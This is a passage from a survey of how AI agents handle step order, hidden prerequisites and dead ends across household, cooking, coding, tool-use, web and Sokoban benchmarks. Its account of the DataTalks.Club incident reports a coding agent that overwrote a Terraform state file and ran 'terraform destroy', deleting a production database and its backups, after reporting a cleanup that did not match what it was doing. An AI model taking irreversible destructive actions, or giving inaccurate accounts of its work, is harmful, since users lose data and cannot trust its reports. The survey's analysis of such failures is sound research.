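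*SGG-ReflAct* (2026) found the opposite pattern. For all three models it tested, placing two objects was the hardest of the six ALFWorld task types, harder than the tasks that require heating or cooling an object before placing it. Its agents plan with explicit subgoals, which may be why they had less trouble with the ordered tasks.

Models without reasoning can also fail at ordered tasks in ways other than doing the easy step first. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) shows a run in which a model with reasoning switched off had to put a cool tomato in the microwave. It never cooled the tomato and repeated the command "look" until it reached the 40-step limit. Given written instructions for such tasks, the same model cooled the tomato in the fridge and finished the task. Success rates alone would not distinguish the failed run from one in which the agent puts the tomato in the microwave before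 cooling it.

The evidence that models wrongly do the easy step first is therefore strong for models that choose immediately and weak for agents that reason. A more direct test would put a strong reasoning model in the 116 situations that Liu and colleagues collected.

The result for immediate choice still matters because there are good commercial reasons to use models like JEV. Li and colleagues measured a typical response time of 0.2 seconds for JEV and 2.3 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol also cost about 73 times as much per situation. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested a customer-service agent in which JEV chose the actions and a language model still wrote the messages and tool inputs. Letting JEV choose made typical runs faster but lowered the share of runs that succeeded.

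### Judging the same steps afterwards

Liu and colleagues also asked the six models to rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether actions from recorded runs had contributed usefully to the goal. In one version, a model was given the run only up to the action being rated. In the other, it was given the whole run, but not the simulator's verdict on whether the task had succeeded.

In one recorded run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. JEV scored the main steps as follows.

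| Step | Score when the run stops at this step | Score with the whole run visible |
|---|---|---|
| Take the mug from the coffee machine | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Put the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 |

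When JEV judged actions without seeing the rest of the run, it made the same mistake it had made as an actor. It scored the premature placement 0.79 and the trip to the microwave 0.23. The score for the premature placement rose to 0.90 when JEV also saw the simulator's immediate response to each action, presumably because the response confirmed that the mug was now in the cabinet. A reviewer that has to approve a step before it runs can't see what follows either, and Liu and colleagues advise against using decision models to filter actions during a run.

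Seeing the whole run improved the scores but did not fully correct them. JEV still rated the premature placement above going to the microwave. Across the successful runs that started from the 116 situations, its average score for the first action rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it could see the rest of the run. Scores rose for all six models. The team used only successful runs for this comparison, so it is weak evidence of how the models would judge a run in which the agent never heated the mug.

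The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the team asked whether the task would succeed after an action, JEV gave similar scores to every action in a run, since they all led to the same outcome. Actions that achieved a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when the team asked whether the action had helped. Even so, the judges missed many actions that achieved a subgoal. In a run with four such actions, for example, the team checked how many were among the judge's four highest scores. By this measure, Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of them.

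JEV's judgements, though imperfect, were still useful as an extra reward for training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ALFWorld. The trained model completed 82.9% of all tasks and 86.8% of the ordered ones, although JEV itself completed only 14.7% of the ordered tasks. The reward worked best when JEV saw the whole run and judged whether each action had helped. Changing what JEV saw or what it judged lowered results on the ordered tasks by 6.9 to 16.2 points.

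However, JEV's scores account for only part of this success. In earlier work, the same small model learned only from the final outcome of each run and completed 84.5% of cleaning tasks, 78.2% of heating tasks and 59.7% of cooling tasks. Practice in the simulator therefore removes much of the easy-first error even without scores for individual steps. It is unclear how much this helps with tasks the model has not practised.

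### How household tests label errors

A success rate does not show whether an agent forgot a step or put it in the wrong place. *Embodied Agent Interface* tries to separate the two automatically. Models write a complete plan, and a program runs it in a simulator. For each action, it applies these tests in order:

1. If the object does not permit the action, such as opening a shelf, the label is "affordance error".
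2. If the action's effect is already true, such as switching on a light that is on, the label is "additional step".
3. If all the prerequisites hold, there is no error and the program moves on.
4. If the missing prerequisite has never held earlier in the run, the label is "missing step".
5. If it held earlier but no longer does, the label is "wrong order".

The program checks only what has already happened, not whether the needed step comes later in the plan. "Wrong order" therefore means that the agent had a prerequisite and lost it. These tests often give a different result from a check of the whole plan when applied to the server with one free slot.

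| Server plan | Error according to the whole plan | Label from the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, Copy, Switch | Missing step (Upload is absent) | Wrong order |
| Archive, Copy, Upload, Switch | Ordering error (Upload is too late) | Wrong order |
| Archive, Upload, Switch, Copy | Ordering error (Copy is too late) | Missing step |
| Copy, Switch | Missing steps for the goal | None (the plan runs but misses the goal) |

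In the first plan, the slot was free at the start, so the program reports that Copy came too late to use it. In the third, the new database doesn't exist yet when the agent tries to switch to it, so the program reports a missing step, even though Copy comes next. As in the last row, placing the cold mug causes no error, but the plan fails to reach the goal.

The test covers 18 models from 2024 or earlier. On 100 tasks in the BEHAVIOR simulator, which average 14.6 steps, 36% of GPT-4o's plans had a missing step and 9% had steps in the wrong order. The figures were 25% and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 6% and 0% for the early reasoning model o1-preview. Missing steps look far more common than ordering errors, but an unknown share of the steps counted as missing were in the plan too late.

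Few scores on this test are available from 2026. *ReCAPA* (2026), a method for correcting an agent's predictions, produced plans that achieved the goal in 77% of BEHAVIOR tasks and ran without error in 84%. The paper describes these results as better than o1-preview's, but o1-preview scored 81% and 91% in the original study. Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, applied similar labels to tasks with a hidden hazard. In one, a robot has to boil water while a live wire lies on the floor by the kettle, and the correct plan unplugs the wire first. The available actions include ordinary ones, such as grasping an object or going somewhere, and some written for a particular task, such as unplugging the wire. The table gives errors as a share of all plans for the five models with the highest success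 rates.

| Model | Missing step, ordinary actions | Wrong order, ordinary actions | Missing step, new actions | Wrong order, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 24.5% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.25% | 0% | 9% | 1.5% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 25.25% | 0.25% | 4.25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.75% | 0.5% | 2.75% | 4.75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37% | 0% | 5.25% | 6.75% |

For ordinary actions, missing steps are far more common than wrong order in every model. For new actions, wrong order is the more common label in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The task may have drawn the models' attention to the new actions, so that they included them but misplaced them, while leaving out routine steps such as walking to an object. However, the numbers are small, and for Llama 3.3 70B the difference for new actions is about eight plans out of 400.

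The error labels again depend on the labelling rule. Son and colleagues count an error as wrong order if the prerequisite holds "at a different time point", which could be later or earlier. Their results also depend on which prerequisites someone wrote down. In the kettle task, the prerequisites for filling the kettle don't include unplugging the wire, so a robot that fills it beside the live wire breaks no rule at that step.

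*Agent-Diff* has two other categories that could include such failures: agents that plan a subtask but never attempt it, and agents that stop because they wrongly believe they have finished. An agent that leaves a cold mug on the table and stops could fit either category, depending on what it wrote beforehand.

### Steps that take time

In all these tests, an action takes effect at once. Many real steps, such as copying a database or cooking food, take time, and the agent can do something else in the meantime, so it is often best to start the slow step first.

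*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a cooking simulator where some actions, such as cooking, take effect only after a delay. Suppose a burger patty takes five steps to cook and the lettuce takes three steps to cut. If the agent puts the patty on the stove at step 1, the patty is ready at step 6, and the agent can cut the lettuce while it waits. If the agent cuts the lettuce first and starts the patty at step 4, the patty is ready at step 9. Both orders produce a burger, but a run counted as a success only if it took no more than 1.5 times the smallest possible number of steps.

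The best agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, succeeded in 47% of tasks without delays and 11% of tasks with them. Part of this gap comes from length, because the tasks with delays need up to 82 steps and the others at most 63. The agent succeeded in 16% of runs in which it started the slow steps early and 6% of runs in which it did not. This is only a correlation, based on about eleven successes in 100 runs.

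Most failures had more basic causes. In the tasks with delays, 53.4% of failures came mainly from breaking the rule that a station, such as a stove or a cutting board, can hold only one item. An agent that leaves something on the cutting board has to remove it before cutting anything else. In the tasks without delays, the agent more often misunderstood the goal. It sometimes used an ingredient without cutting it and treated the result as finished.

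GPT-4o also did worse on a task with a strict order. In this burger task, which had no delays, every ingredient had to go on in a set order, and GPT-4o succeeded in 20% of attempts. It succeeded in 50% of attempts at the next task, which was longer (36 steps instead of 23) but left some of the order open. Each task had only ten attempts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried giving the agent more detail about the simulator's rules, on 30 of the tasks with delays. Failures from the one-item rule fell from eight to four, but overall success rose only from 30% to 40%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Failures from misreading the state rose from five to seven. In these failures, the agent assumed that any meat on a stove was already cooked.

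## Prerequisites the agent cannot see in software, tool and web tasks

In the tests described so far, somebody had written down the prerequisites, and a program rejected any action whose prerequisites were not met. In real systems, a command may need a login, a customer's record number, an installed package or a file on a particular computer, and often no document lists these prerequisites. If one is missing, the system sometimes returns an error. In worse cases, the command runs and does something the agent did not intend.

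### The DataTalks.Club incident

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev's platform for online courses. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) describes the events hour by hour. It is one person's account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* draws on it and one news report.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a *state file*, which records the real servers and databases it manages. The command "terraform plan" lists the changes Terraform would make, "terraform apply" makes them, and "terraform destroy" deletes everything the state file records. All three commands rely on having the correct state file.

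Grigorev made the first risky decision before any prerequisite was missing. He wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he overruled the agent to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing one set-up. After that, a Terraform command meant for the new website could also affect the course platform.

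At about 10 pm, Grigorev let the agent run "terraform plan" and then "terraform apply". The unmet prerequisite was the state file, which was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started to build everything again. Grigorev knew he had changed computers but assumed the file was stored online. The agent could have noticed the symptom, because the plan listed many new resources for a system that already existed. Grigorev had not reviewed the plan. When he saw the long list, he stopped the agent and asked about it, and the agent explained that Terraform was treating the infrastructure as absent. By then, Terraform had created some duplicates.

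Deleting the duplicates safely required a reliable way to tell them from the live system. Grigorev asked the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tools and delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified them and was deleting them, which sounded right to him, so he let it continue.

Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder, including the missing state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. He thought the cleanup was finished, but the agent was still working. It unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The old file listed the live course platform, so restoring it during the cleanup was dangerous.

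The agent then said it could not finish with the command-line tools and would run "terraform destroy" instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This was safe only if the active state file listed only the duplicates. The agent had unpacked the archive and could have inspected the file first. Grigorev knew what the archive contained but did not know that the agent had unpacked it. The agent's reasoning seemed logical to him, so he did not stop the command. It deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automated backups, which together held two and a half years of students' work.

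The agent's argument for "terraform destroy" would have been reasonable just before the agent unpacked the archive, when the command would probably have removed only duplicates. In causal-link terms, "terraform apply" established a condition that "terraform destroy" needed, a state file listing the duplicates, and unpacking the archive undid that condition before the agent used it.

Terraform accepted both "apply" and "destroy" because each had what it needed to run. The unmet prerequisites were those for the commands to do what Grigorev wanted, and Terraform has no rule about that. A checker that checked only Terraform's own requirements would therefore have approved both.

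Recovery also had an unseen prerequisite, a backup that survives the deletion of the database. Grigorev had relied on automatic backups without fully testing whether he could restore from them, and they disappeared along with the database. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev calls the incident his own fault and has since moved the state file to shared online storage, so it no longer depends on one computer. He also now runs all Terraform commands himself.

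### Missing files and packages in coding tasks

Unmet prerequisites in coding tasks are usually less dramatic, and they are common. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, examined 4,398 recorded runs in which an agent tried to fix problems in Python software. For each tool call a, they considered the set φ(a) of facts that the call takes for granted, such as the existence of a file. The call has an unmet prerequisite in state s if the set

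H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}

contains anything. This is the same test as pre(a) ⊆ s in a planning problem, except that nobody has written pre(a) down. Someone has to work it out from the command and the code it runs.

Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 relied on at least one false assumption.

| What the call wrongly assumed | Share of the 9,595 calls |
|---|---|
| A path given to the file editor | 36.2% |
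| A module or package it could import | 24.5% |
| A function, class or other name in the code | 17.5% |
| The format of the tool call | 12.7% |
| Another file, path or working directory | 7.2% |
| The editor's state, such as which file was open | 2.0% |
| The version of a package or of Python | under 0.1% |

These categories do not show how many of the errors were ordering errors. If Python can't find a package that an agent tries to import, the agent may have forgotten to install it or meant to install it later, or the package may not exist under that name, in which case no order of steps would help. Both examples that Shan and colleagues illustrate involve wrong names. In one, the agent imports "env" from a module that has only "Env", and in the other it looks for "textual.src" when the folder is "src/textual".

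The editor-state category is probably the closest to ordering errors, since an agent has to open a file before editing it. But it also includes wrong line numbers, and it accounts for only 2% of the total. Agents that recovered needed a median of three steps, but this figure doesn't distinguish ordering errors from other mistakes, because a recovery could mean either installing a package or correcting its name. Separating the cases would require checking whether a later step in the same run made the false assumption true.

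Failed runs were more likely than successful ones to contain such a call (46.6% against 32.3%). Much of this gap may be because the failed runs were almost twice as long. Per call, the rates were about 8.2% and 6.2%.

### Tool calls that depend on earlier calls

When agents use business software, the missing prerequisite is often an identifier. A user may ask an agent to email Maria, but the email system needs the specific record for that Maria. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) treats this as a formal prerequisite. Each tool has a list of the kinds of record it needs, and a call may run only if the agent has found a specific record for every mandatory entry. This stops the agent from calling the tool too early, with a name instead of an identifier. But the condition only requires a record of the right kind, so on its own it would also accept a record for a different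 Maria.

Other prerequisites concern the state of a device. *ToolSandbox* (2024) tests agents with simulated tools, some of which depend on settings that the user never mentions. Sending a message requires cellular service, and turning on cellular service requires low-battery mode to be off. If the phone starts in low-battery mode with no service, the agent has to turn off low-battery mode and then turn on cellular service before it can send anything. In the paper's example, the agent tries to send a message first and gets a connection error. It should infer from the error that it needs to turn on cellular service and try again.

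An agent that recovers in this way can end up with the same result as one that got the order right, so a test that only checks the result will miss the error. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, therefore replayed each run from the start to find its first invalid call. In one example, an agent that has to delete a contact enters the phone number instead of the contact's identifier, and the system rejects the call. The agent then searches for the contact, which it should have done first, gets the identifier and deletes the right record.

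The table compares a plain ReAct agent with one that first wrote an unchecked plan and then followed it. Both agents used GPT-5.4 and were tested on ToolSandbox, BFCL and τ³-bench. BFCL tests function calls over several turns of conversation, and τ³-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop.

| Test and agent | Runs with an invalid call | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, ReAct | 61 of 200 | 61% |
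| BFCL, following a plan | 106 of 200 | 94% |
| ToolSandbox, ReAct | 52 of 200 | 59% |
| ToolSandbox, following a plan | 103 of 200 | 69% |
| τ³-bench, ReAct | 9 of 164 | 43% |
| τ³-bench, following a plan | 12 of 164 | 51% |

On the first two tests, following a plan raised the success rate but also made invalid calls much more common. A plausible reason is that the agent writes the plan before looking anything up, so it guesses at identifiers and settings. The agents often recovered from these errors. On BFCL, 88% of the plan-following runs with an invalid call still succeeded, compared with none of the ReAct runs. Both tests allowed recovery, and the trade-off would be different if a rejected call cost money or ended the run.

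In the τ³-bench results, only 9 of the 164 ReAct runs contained an invalid call, yet more than half of all runs failed. By the published counts, over nine in ten of the failed runs contained no invalid call. An agent can therefore respect every prerequisite that the software enforces and still fail most of the time. In contrast, the agents in the planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues failed mainly through inapplicable steps.

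Rezaeian and colleagues assigned each first invalid call to one of five causes, such as a missing value or an unmet prerequisite, but they do not report counts for each cause, so the share of ordering errors is unknown here too.

#### When the rule states the order

Sometimes an organisation requires an order that its software does not enforce, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account. These ordering errors are easier to count because the rule specifies which step must come first. *SOPBench* (2025) tests whether agents follow such operating procedures when they use tools. *CCTU* (2026) includes the required order in the user's request, such as "call X first, then Y", and uses a language model to turn each requirement into an ordered list of tools.

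*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested agents that had to record a successful verification before using any tool that changes data. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with no extra controls, broke this rule in 4.3% of its data-changing calls. With a gate that blocked any such call until the verification was done, none of 467 calls broke the rule. The success rate was 49.0% with the gate and 46.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

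An error rate of 4.3% is low, but an agent that makes thousands of changes a day would make dozens of unauthorised ones. Even this measurement does not fully separate the two types of error, because a change made before verification counts the same whether the agent verified the customer afterwards or never did.

### Finding the missing steps among 1,665 tools

In the examples above, the agent knows which tools exist. Large companies may have thousands of tools, too many to describe in the text a model reads. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can see a tool only after searching for it, and each search returns up to 30 tools. Each task needs a chain of five to nine different tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

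The prerequisites are pieces of information. For example, one tool returns the status of a refund but requires an order number. An agent that knows only the customer's name has to find another tool, or a series of tools, to get the order number from the name. The task does not mention these intermediate steps.

| Model | Correct answers | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% |
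| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 10.1% |

Invalid calls include calls that use information the agent does not yet have, as well as calls to tools it has not found and calls with badly formed inputs. Invalid calls explain only part of the difference between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made few of them and still failed almost half of the tasks.

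Agents could search forward, for what they can do with the information they have, or backward, for tools that produce the information they want. An agent that searches backward from "refund status" learns that it needs an order number, a prerequisite it could not see before. Weak models rarely searched backward. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved no tasks, made more than 16 forward searches for every backward one. Across the ten models tested, those with a larger share of backward searches tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.80), though this could simply be because stronger models do more things well.

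Agents often went wrong even after finding a useful tool. Liu and colleagues looked at calls in failed runs that produced nothing useful for any route to the answer. Before 78% of these calls, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved it forward. Agents tended to pick tools from their most recent searches, while the useful one had often appeared earlier. In most of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent made some progress, then took a wrong turn and made no more.

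#### Tools that fail silently

The team also blocked some tools but always left at least one route to the answer. A blocked tool could return an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable", or silently return a wrong value, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. Alternatively, the search could return a similar tool with a different purpose, such as one that reports the order's status instead of the refund's.

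GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52% to about 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was also the longest. Silent failures hurt performance most in all four models compared. Agents never used an explicit error message as input to a later call, but after a silent failure, GPT-5.4 passed the false value to another tool in 55.9% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 75.5%.

A false value is harmful because it seems to satisfy the next prerequisite. For example, if the next tool requires an order number and the agent has a false value in its place, the agent goes ahead. Only a check on the value itself would catch this. Even after explicit errors, agents sometimes kept searching for tools that would use the value they had failed to get.

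Tool failures seem to be easier to handle when a model only has to choose its next action than when it must also find the alternative and follow it to the end, as in PlanBench-XL. Sun and colleagues tested the single decision in 300 cases from the Agent Planning Benchmark, where models got a bad result from an important tool and had a substitute available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 78%. GPT-4o did so in only 42.3%, and more often used some other tool for a different purpose.

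#### Giving up too early or too late

GPT-5.4 explicitly gave up in 77.3% of its failed PlanBench-XL runs, excluding formatting failures, even though the instructions said that every task was solvable. Telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, improved most models by less than five percentage points.

The opposite error was common in the Agent Planning Benchmark, where even GPT-5 went ahead with most tasks that lacked necessary information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, refusing 65% of them. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B noticed a missing tool in 2% of cases. Sun and colleagues found that models often filled such gaps with assumptions, and an assumed order number causes the same problems as one from a tool that silently failed.

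The two benchmarks used different models and different kinds of tasks, so they don't show that the same agent makes both errors. But an agent that can't see what a task requires has little basis for deciding whether to keep looking or stop.

Extra tools also make planning in advance harder. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Its accuracy in choosing next actions fell less, from 85.3% to 78.7%.

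### Good plans and failed clicks on the web

Websites rarely show the prerequisites for an action. For example, one task in a study of web agents is to find the GameStop shop nearest to a given postcode and set it as the home store. The agent has to find the shop before setting it as the home store, and the site may require other things along the way.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, examined whether such tasks fail because of the plan or its execution. They used 104 tasks on live websites and divided the agent's work into three parts. First, the model writes a high-level plan of subgoals, such as "filter by price". Then it carries out each subgoal by clicking, typing and opening links, and a language model judges whether the subgoal has been achieved. If a subgoal keeps failing, the model can revise the plan once.

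The high-level plans were mostly sound. Compared with plans based on experts' notes, GPT-5 nano's ordinary-language plans left out 4.2% of the steps, and its PDDL-style plans left out 2.2%. Excess detail was more common. The expert plans averaged about three subgoals, the PDDL-style plans 4.4 and the ordinary-language plans 5.5. The comparison has no category for steps in the wrong order, so it does not measure how often the models misplaced one.

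The models still failed most tasks when given the human plan instead of their own. GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time, and when it tried to open a link directly, the page did not exist 32% of the time.

An action can have no effect because the agent chose the wrong button, or because the button does nothing until the agent fills in another field. Only the second case is an unmet prerequisite, and the study does not distinguish between the two. It does show that an agent needs more than a correct list of subgoals. The prerequisites for individual clicks are specific to the website, and even the human plans did not mention them.

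The results for replanning fit this explanation. Revising the plan once, after the agent had explored the site, substantially raised GPT-5 nano's success, although the new plans resembled the human ones less. In the PDDL plans, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The new plans may have left out some of these steps because the agent had already done them, but Aghzal and colleagues did not test this. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning.

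All three models are small and date from 2025, and GPT-5 nano also judged whether the tasks had succeeded. Stronger models would probably complete more of the tasks. The finding that planning and execution can fail separately is more likely to last than the percentages are.

### Preparing when nothing signals a need

An agent can learn from an error message that something is missing, often in enough detail to fix it. Without one, it has to think of the prerequisite itself. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in an online survival game. Fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each controlled a character in the same world for seven hours. All used the Claude Code harness and had access to the game's guides. Characters had to find food, make equipment, build shelters and explore dungeons.

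Almost every agent eventually recovered when the game signalled a problem. All the characters that ran out of food found some and ate it. Every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground later found a valid site. Of the agents that lacked materials for an item or lost a fight, all but one recovered. But recovery could be slow. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 building sites rejected before it succeeded, which suggests that it was trying places more or less at random.

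Preparation was much weaker. Characters had five slots for equipment such as weapons and armour, and 12 of the 14 agents filled two at most. The game did not stop a badly equipped character from entering a dungeon, so the agents got no warning. Only four got past the first floor. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, reached the fifth floor and defeated two of the game's bosses.

An agent can enter the dungeon without equipment but needs it to do well inside. Copy was likewise possible on the server with one free slot, and the trouble came later. The link between equipment and success in ASIWorld is only a correlation, since the stronger models may also have fought better. Each model played only once, and an agent that spent hours on a shelter had less time for dungeons. Claude Opus 5.5 built no shelter.

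The shelters are a clearer example because the missing step needed few materials and the guide described it. A complete shelter had 37 pieces and took hundreds of actions to gather and carry materials. It also needed a door lock, which required two pieces of wood and one stone and was described on the same page of the guide. Five agents built all 37 pieces. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other things without fitting it. The game's piece counter read 37/37 once the walls, roof and furniture were finished, and there was no counter for the lock.

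## Steps that make the goal unreachable

Some mistakes make the goal unreachable even though every step the agent has taken was allowed and none has failed. Forgetting a door lock is different, because the agent can go back and fit it later.

Running Copy first on the server with one free slot makes the goal unreachable. Only three states can follow, counting the one right after the copy.

| Latest step | Facts that hold afterwards | Why Archive is impossible |
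|---|---|---|
| Copy | old database, new database, traffic on old | The slot is full |
| Switch | old database, new database, traffic on new | The slot is full |
| Delete old | new database, traffic on new, slot free | The old database is gone |

After Copy, the agent can only apply Switch. It can then delete the old database or repeat Switch, which changes nothing. After the deletion, it can only repeat Switch. No archive exists in any of these states, and the agent can't reach one from them, because Archive needs the old database and a free slot at the same time. With no archive to upload, the agent can free the slot only by deleting the old database.

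An agent that plans Copy, Switch, Archive, Upload therefore makes the goal unreachable at step one, but it gets its first error only at step three, because Archive has no free slot. The obvious repair is to free a slot, but that means deleting the database the agent was supposed to archive.

The server can reach ten states. The agent can still reach the goal from seven of them, including two in which it has already done so. The only step that leads from those seven to a dead end is Copy, when it is the first step. A program that searches the states can find this step in advance.

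Whether a state is a dead end depends on which steps are available. If somebody could add a second slot, the agent could still recover after Copy or Switch, but not after deleting the old database. In the DataTalks.Club incident, Grigorev could not restore his database himself, but AWS staff could.

Copy makes the goal unreachable by using up a resource. A step can also remove an option without using anything up, such as pushing a box into a corner it can never leave. Several purchases that each seem reasonable can together leave too little money for something essential. A full slot is easy to notice by looking at the server. To notice that a box is stuck, the agent has to work out which moves remain, and to notice that the remaining budget is too small, it has to add up the cost of everything it still needs.

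### The push that loses the level

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into an unmarked corner is stuck there and the level can't be solved. Sokoban is useful for studying dead ends because a program can identify the exact push that caused one.

*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses GridProbe, a test that includes 225 solvable Sokoban levels with one to three boxes. The models received each level both as an image and as text. In one setting, they wrote the whole solution at once. In the other, they made up to three moves at a time and then saw the new board. Both settings allowed three times as many moves as the reference solution, which typically has 19. After every push, a solver checked whether the level was still solvable.

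The team also tested the models on mazes, which use the same kind of grid but have no boxes, so the player can undo every move by walking back.

| Model and input | Sokoban, whole plan | Sokoban, up to three moves at a time | Maze, whole plan | Maze, up to three moves at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, image | 61.8% | 81.3% | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| GPT-6.1, text | 66.2% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 96.4% |
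| Gemini 3.8 Flash, image | 82.2% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | 80.0% | 84.0% | 98.7% | 100% |

Both models could apply the rules to a single move. On the smaller boards, they predicted the type of result correctly at least 98% of the time, including whether a wall or another box would block a push. They had more trouble with levels that required more planning. When GPT-6.1 wrote whole plans, its success rate with image input fell from 78.7% on levels with one box to 45.3% on levels with three. With text input, it fell from 77.3% to 53.3%. Levels with more boxes also need longer solutions, so dead ends alone do not explain the decline.

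The table below gives the published counts of how the runs ended, added up across both models and both kinds of input. That makes 900 runs for each way of playing.

| Ending | Whole plan | Up to three moves at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 653 | 760 |
| Dead end | 85 | 131 |
| Any other failure | 162 | 9 |

When the models saw the board after every few moves, they reached more dead ends, which accounted for 131 of the 140 failures. They almost stopped failing in other ways, such as running out of moves or never pushing a box. Seeing the board lets a model correct a wrong belief about where the player is standing, but the model still can't free a box that is already stuck.

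It is less clear why dead ends became more common. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 26 dead ends in 450 whole plans to 60 in 450 runs with feedback, even though it solved slightly more levels. Some of the whole plans that ran out of moves might have reached a dead end if they had continued. The models may also have planned less thoroughly when they only had to supply three moves. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspected something similar of their step-by-step agents, but neither study tested this explanation.

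A simple rule could catch many of the losing pushes. GPT-6.1's whole plans reached 59 dead ends, and in 41 of them the model had pushed a box into a corner or against a wall with no marked square along it. In another 14, only the solver's full search could prove that the level was lost.

In the mazes, the same two models failed only 9 of 900 runs when they moved a few steps at a time, compared with 140 in Sokoban. The ability to undo moves probably explains part of the difference, but mazes are also easier in other ways. The longest maze needs 17 moves, while the longest Sokoban level needs 67, and a maze player only has to track one moving thing.

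#### Looking more often

If a model can't undo a push, it might help to look at the board just before a risky one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PACE* of a model that commits to four moves (left, left, left, up) without looking at the board in between. It miscounts the pushes, and the third move drives a box into a corner. They trained a small model to choose whether to make one, two, four or eight moves before looking again. On the same level, the trained model looks again after the risky push and then solves the puzzle.

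Across all their Sokoban levels, though, the share solved rose only from 32.8% with the best fixed number of moves to 35.9%. On sliding puzzles, where every move is reversible, it rose from 45.3% to 60.9%. The two puzzles had different limits on how often the model could look, so reversibility may not explain the difference. In GridProbe, letting GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash make up to five or seven moves at a time instead of three did not consistently lower their success, and a model that looks before a push still has to recognise that the push is bad.

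#### Training on correct solutions

Showing a model correct solutions may not teach it which pushes to avoid. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 8,000 levels with their solutions. With text input and feedback, its success rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7%, and its dead ends rose from 135 to 159 out of 225. This may be because correct solutions never show what happens after a wrong push. The trained model also made more moves per turn, which may have contributed.

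Training the same model only to read boards from images worked better. Its success rate with images rose from 5.8% to 20.4%, but the number of dead ends barely changed, from 157 to 155. The improvement came from runs in which the model had previously wandered until it ran out of moves or turns.

#### Sokoban without dead ends

Models can also do poorly on Sokoban puzzles that have no dead ends. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on straight corridors with the player at one end, the marked square at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction, and the box cannot get stuck before it reaches the marked square. The models still failed more and more often once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

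Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to counting errors. If a model miscounts with probability p at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length ℓ right is roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. When p is 2%, that chance is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. The test required exactly the right number of moves, so a plan with one extra step failed. GPT-5-mini improved only modestly when it could pass the puzzle to a planning program, because it often described a corridor of the wrong length.

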